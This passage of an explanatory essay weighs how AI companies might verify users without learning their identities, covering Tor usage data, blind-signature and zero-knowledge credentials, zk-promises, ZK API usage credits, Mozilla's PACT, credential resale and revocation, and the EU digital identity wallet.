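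The Tor Project objected that the split was flawed, since news organisations and Facebook also run onion services, and people do harmful things on ordinary websites too. That is a fair criticism of treating the 6.7 percent as a count of criminals. Still, there is evidence that harmful content makes up a much larger share of onion services than of the ordinary web. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 survey that found such material on 206 of 1,171 onion services, and later measurements in which sites hosting it were the most visited. A Lawfare article argues that onion services bring drugs and abuse images into every community while avoiding the public pressure that has made other platforms change their rules.

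The finding about the other 93 percent is more useful to AI companies. By this measure, a person who opens an AI company's ordinary website through Tor is in the group that Jardine and colleagues considered probably harmless. Blocking Tor's exit nodes would therefore mostly affect that group, and it would not affect the onion markets where people might sell verified accounts. However, the study didn't measure how many Tor users misuse AI, and its data are from before chatbots were popular.

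### Proving "verified and not banned" without a name

An anonymous credential is digital proof that somebody has checked your identity, without revealing who you are. In principle, it could replace the passport scan at an AI company. Adler and colleagues propose a version that requires that each issuer give a person only one credential and that nobody be able to connect the person's activity at different services. Their main aim was to tell people from bots, but the same method could support an identity check.

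It could work like this:

1. Alice shows her passport to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer makes sure that she doesn't already have a credential.
2. Her phone invents a long secret number, scrambles it and sends the scrambled version for the issuer to sign. This is called a blind signature, and it is like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.
3. The phone unscrambles the result. It now holds the issuer's valid signature on a number that the issuer has never seen.
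4. When Alice opens an AI account, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces the company she holds a signed secret without revealing the secret or the signature.
5. The phone also combines the secret with the company's name to make a pseudonym. It is always the same at that company and different everywhere else, so Alice can't open a second account there.

If Alice breaks the rules, the company bans the pseudonym. It never learns her name, and the issuer never learns which companies she uses. But all her conversations with that company are linked to one pseudonym, and after a few months they may mention her job, her town and her children's ages.

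*zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also prevents the company from linking a user's visits. At each visit, Alice's phone leaves a random-looking ticket and keeps a record of it. If staff later find that someone used a visit to write malware, they post that visit's ticket on a public list, marked as a ban. The next time Alice logs in, her phone must prove, without revealing anything else, that it has recently checked its tickets against the list, say within 24 hours, and that none of them led to a ban.

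This scheme is fast enough for everyday use. Shih and colleagues report that the server can verify a proof in under four milliseconds and that the user's device needs less than a second in realistic cases. In the first scheme of this kind, *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials*, users had to prove that no entry on the blocklist was theirs, so the work grew with every ban. Neither scheme gives an outside party the power to unmask users.

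If a provider can't tell which visits come from the same user, users gain privacy but misuse becomes harder to catch. Anthropic found the distillation networks by connecting thousands of similar requests, which would have been harder under such a system. Investigators would also lose the name on file, and helping investigators is the best-supported benefit of KYC in banking. A company might reasonably accept a stable pseudonym for ordinary use and require real names only for the riskiest capabilities.

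Another proposal, *ZK API Usage Credits* by Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, does without the identity check. Users would pay for AI in advance and then send requests that the provider cannot connect to the payment or to each other. They would also leave a second deposit, which the provider could destroy if they broke its rules but could not keep, so it would gain nothing from false accusations. A well-funded criminal could pay another deposit, so how much this deters him depends on how much use he gets out of each one.

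People who replied to the proposal pointed out that hiding the payment does not hide the person. An engineer who had worked on running AI models explained that the length and timing of answers could be enough to link one user's requests. Another person thought that anyone who used the service for long would give themselves away in their prompts. A defender of the proposal answered that other tools can protect the prompts. They can, but a provider has to read the prompts, or have software read them, to catch misuse.

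### Resale, revocation and the issuer

Anonymous credentials don't prevent people from selling access. Someone can pass the identity check and sell the resulting proofs, and *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) concludes that the system can't distinguish this from a person letting a program act for them. People have already rented out their keys at Idena, a project that tested whether its users were human.

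A limit of one account per person restricts what each seller can rent out, and a ban can permanently end that person's sales at that company. An ordinary passport check can do the same if the company keeps a record of the passport. But someone who lends his passport to a relay has to worry that police will find his name in the company's files. An anonymous credential removes that worry, so rented accounts could become cheaper.

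Revocation is also awkward. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that simple blind-signed tokens stay valid until the issuer's key expires, so a website can block one bad request, but the sender can keep using their other tokens. Newer designs replace the credential after each use, which lets a website block a user by refusing to return an updated one. Mozilla (2026) describes one such design, PACT, and The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* covers the companies' joint work on it.

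Several websites could share the service that updates PACT credentials, so bad behaviour on one would reduce a person's access to all of them. AI companies could use this to share bans without sharing names. Mistaken bans would be shared too, and Mozilla acknowledges that a service covering many websites could concentrate power. PACT also relies on things like a paid subscription or a phone number, not a passport, so it is better at limiting how much one person can do than at showing that someone has checked their identity.

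Honest people who lose their phones need a replacement credential. Adler and colleagues note that if issuers make replacement too easy, people can collect several credentials, but if they make it too hard, a theft can lock someone out of services they depend on.

The system also depends on its issuers, so the laxest-provider problem recurs among them. A corrupt issuer can sign credentials for people who don't exist, and every company that trusts it will let them in. To protect privacy, PACT hides which issuer vouched for a user, so a website can't give newcomers from a careful issuer more access than those from a careless one. Mozilla says that in practice the website has to base everyone's starting access on the weakest issuer.

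Governments are the obvious issuers, since they already check identities, but Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. In Porcelli's analysis, a state that ran the issuer would know who had obtained proofs and how often, but not where they had used them. The state could also stop a person from getting more proofs.

The European Union is closest to having the necessary documents, because its law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. A Latvian official says practically no country will meet the deadline, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) gives the new expected date. Even then, the wallets will not be able to limit a person to one pseudonym. Porcelli explains that the current design lets users delete a pseudonym and get another,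 so someone banned by a company that relied on pseudonyms alone could return under a new one.
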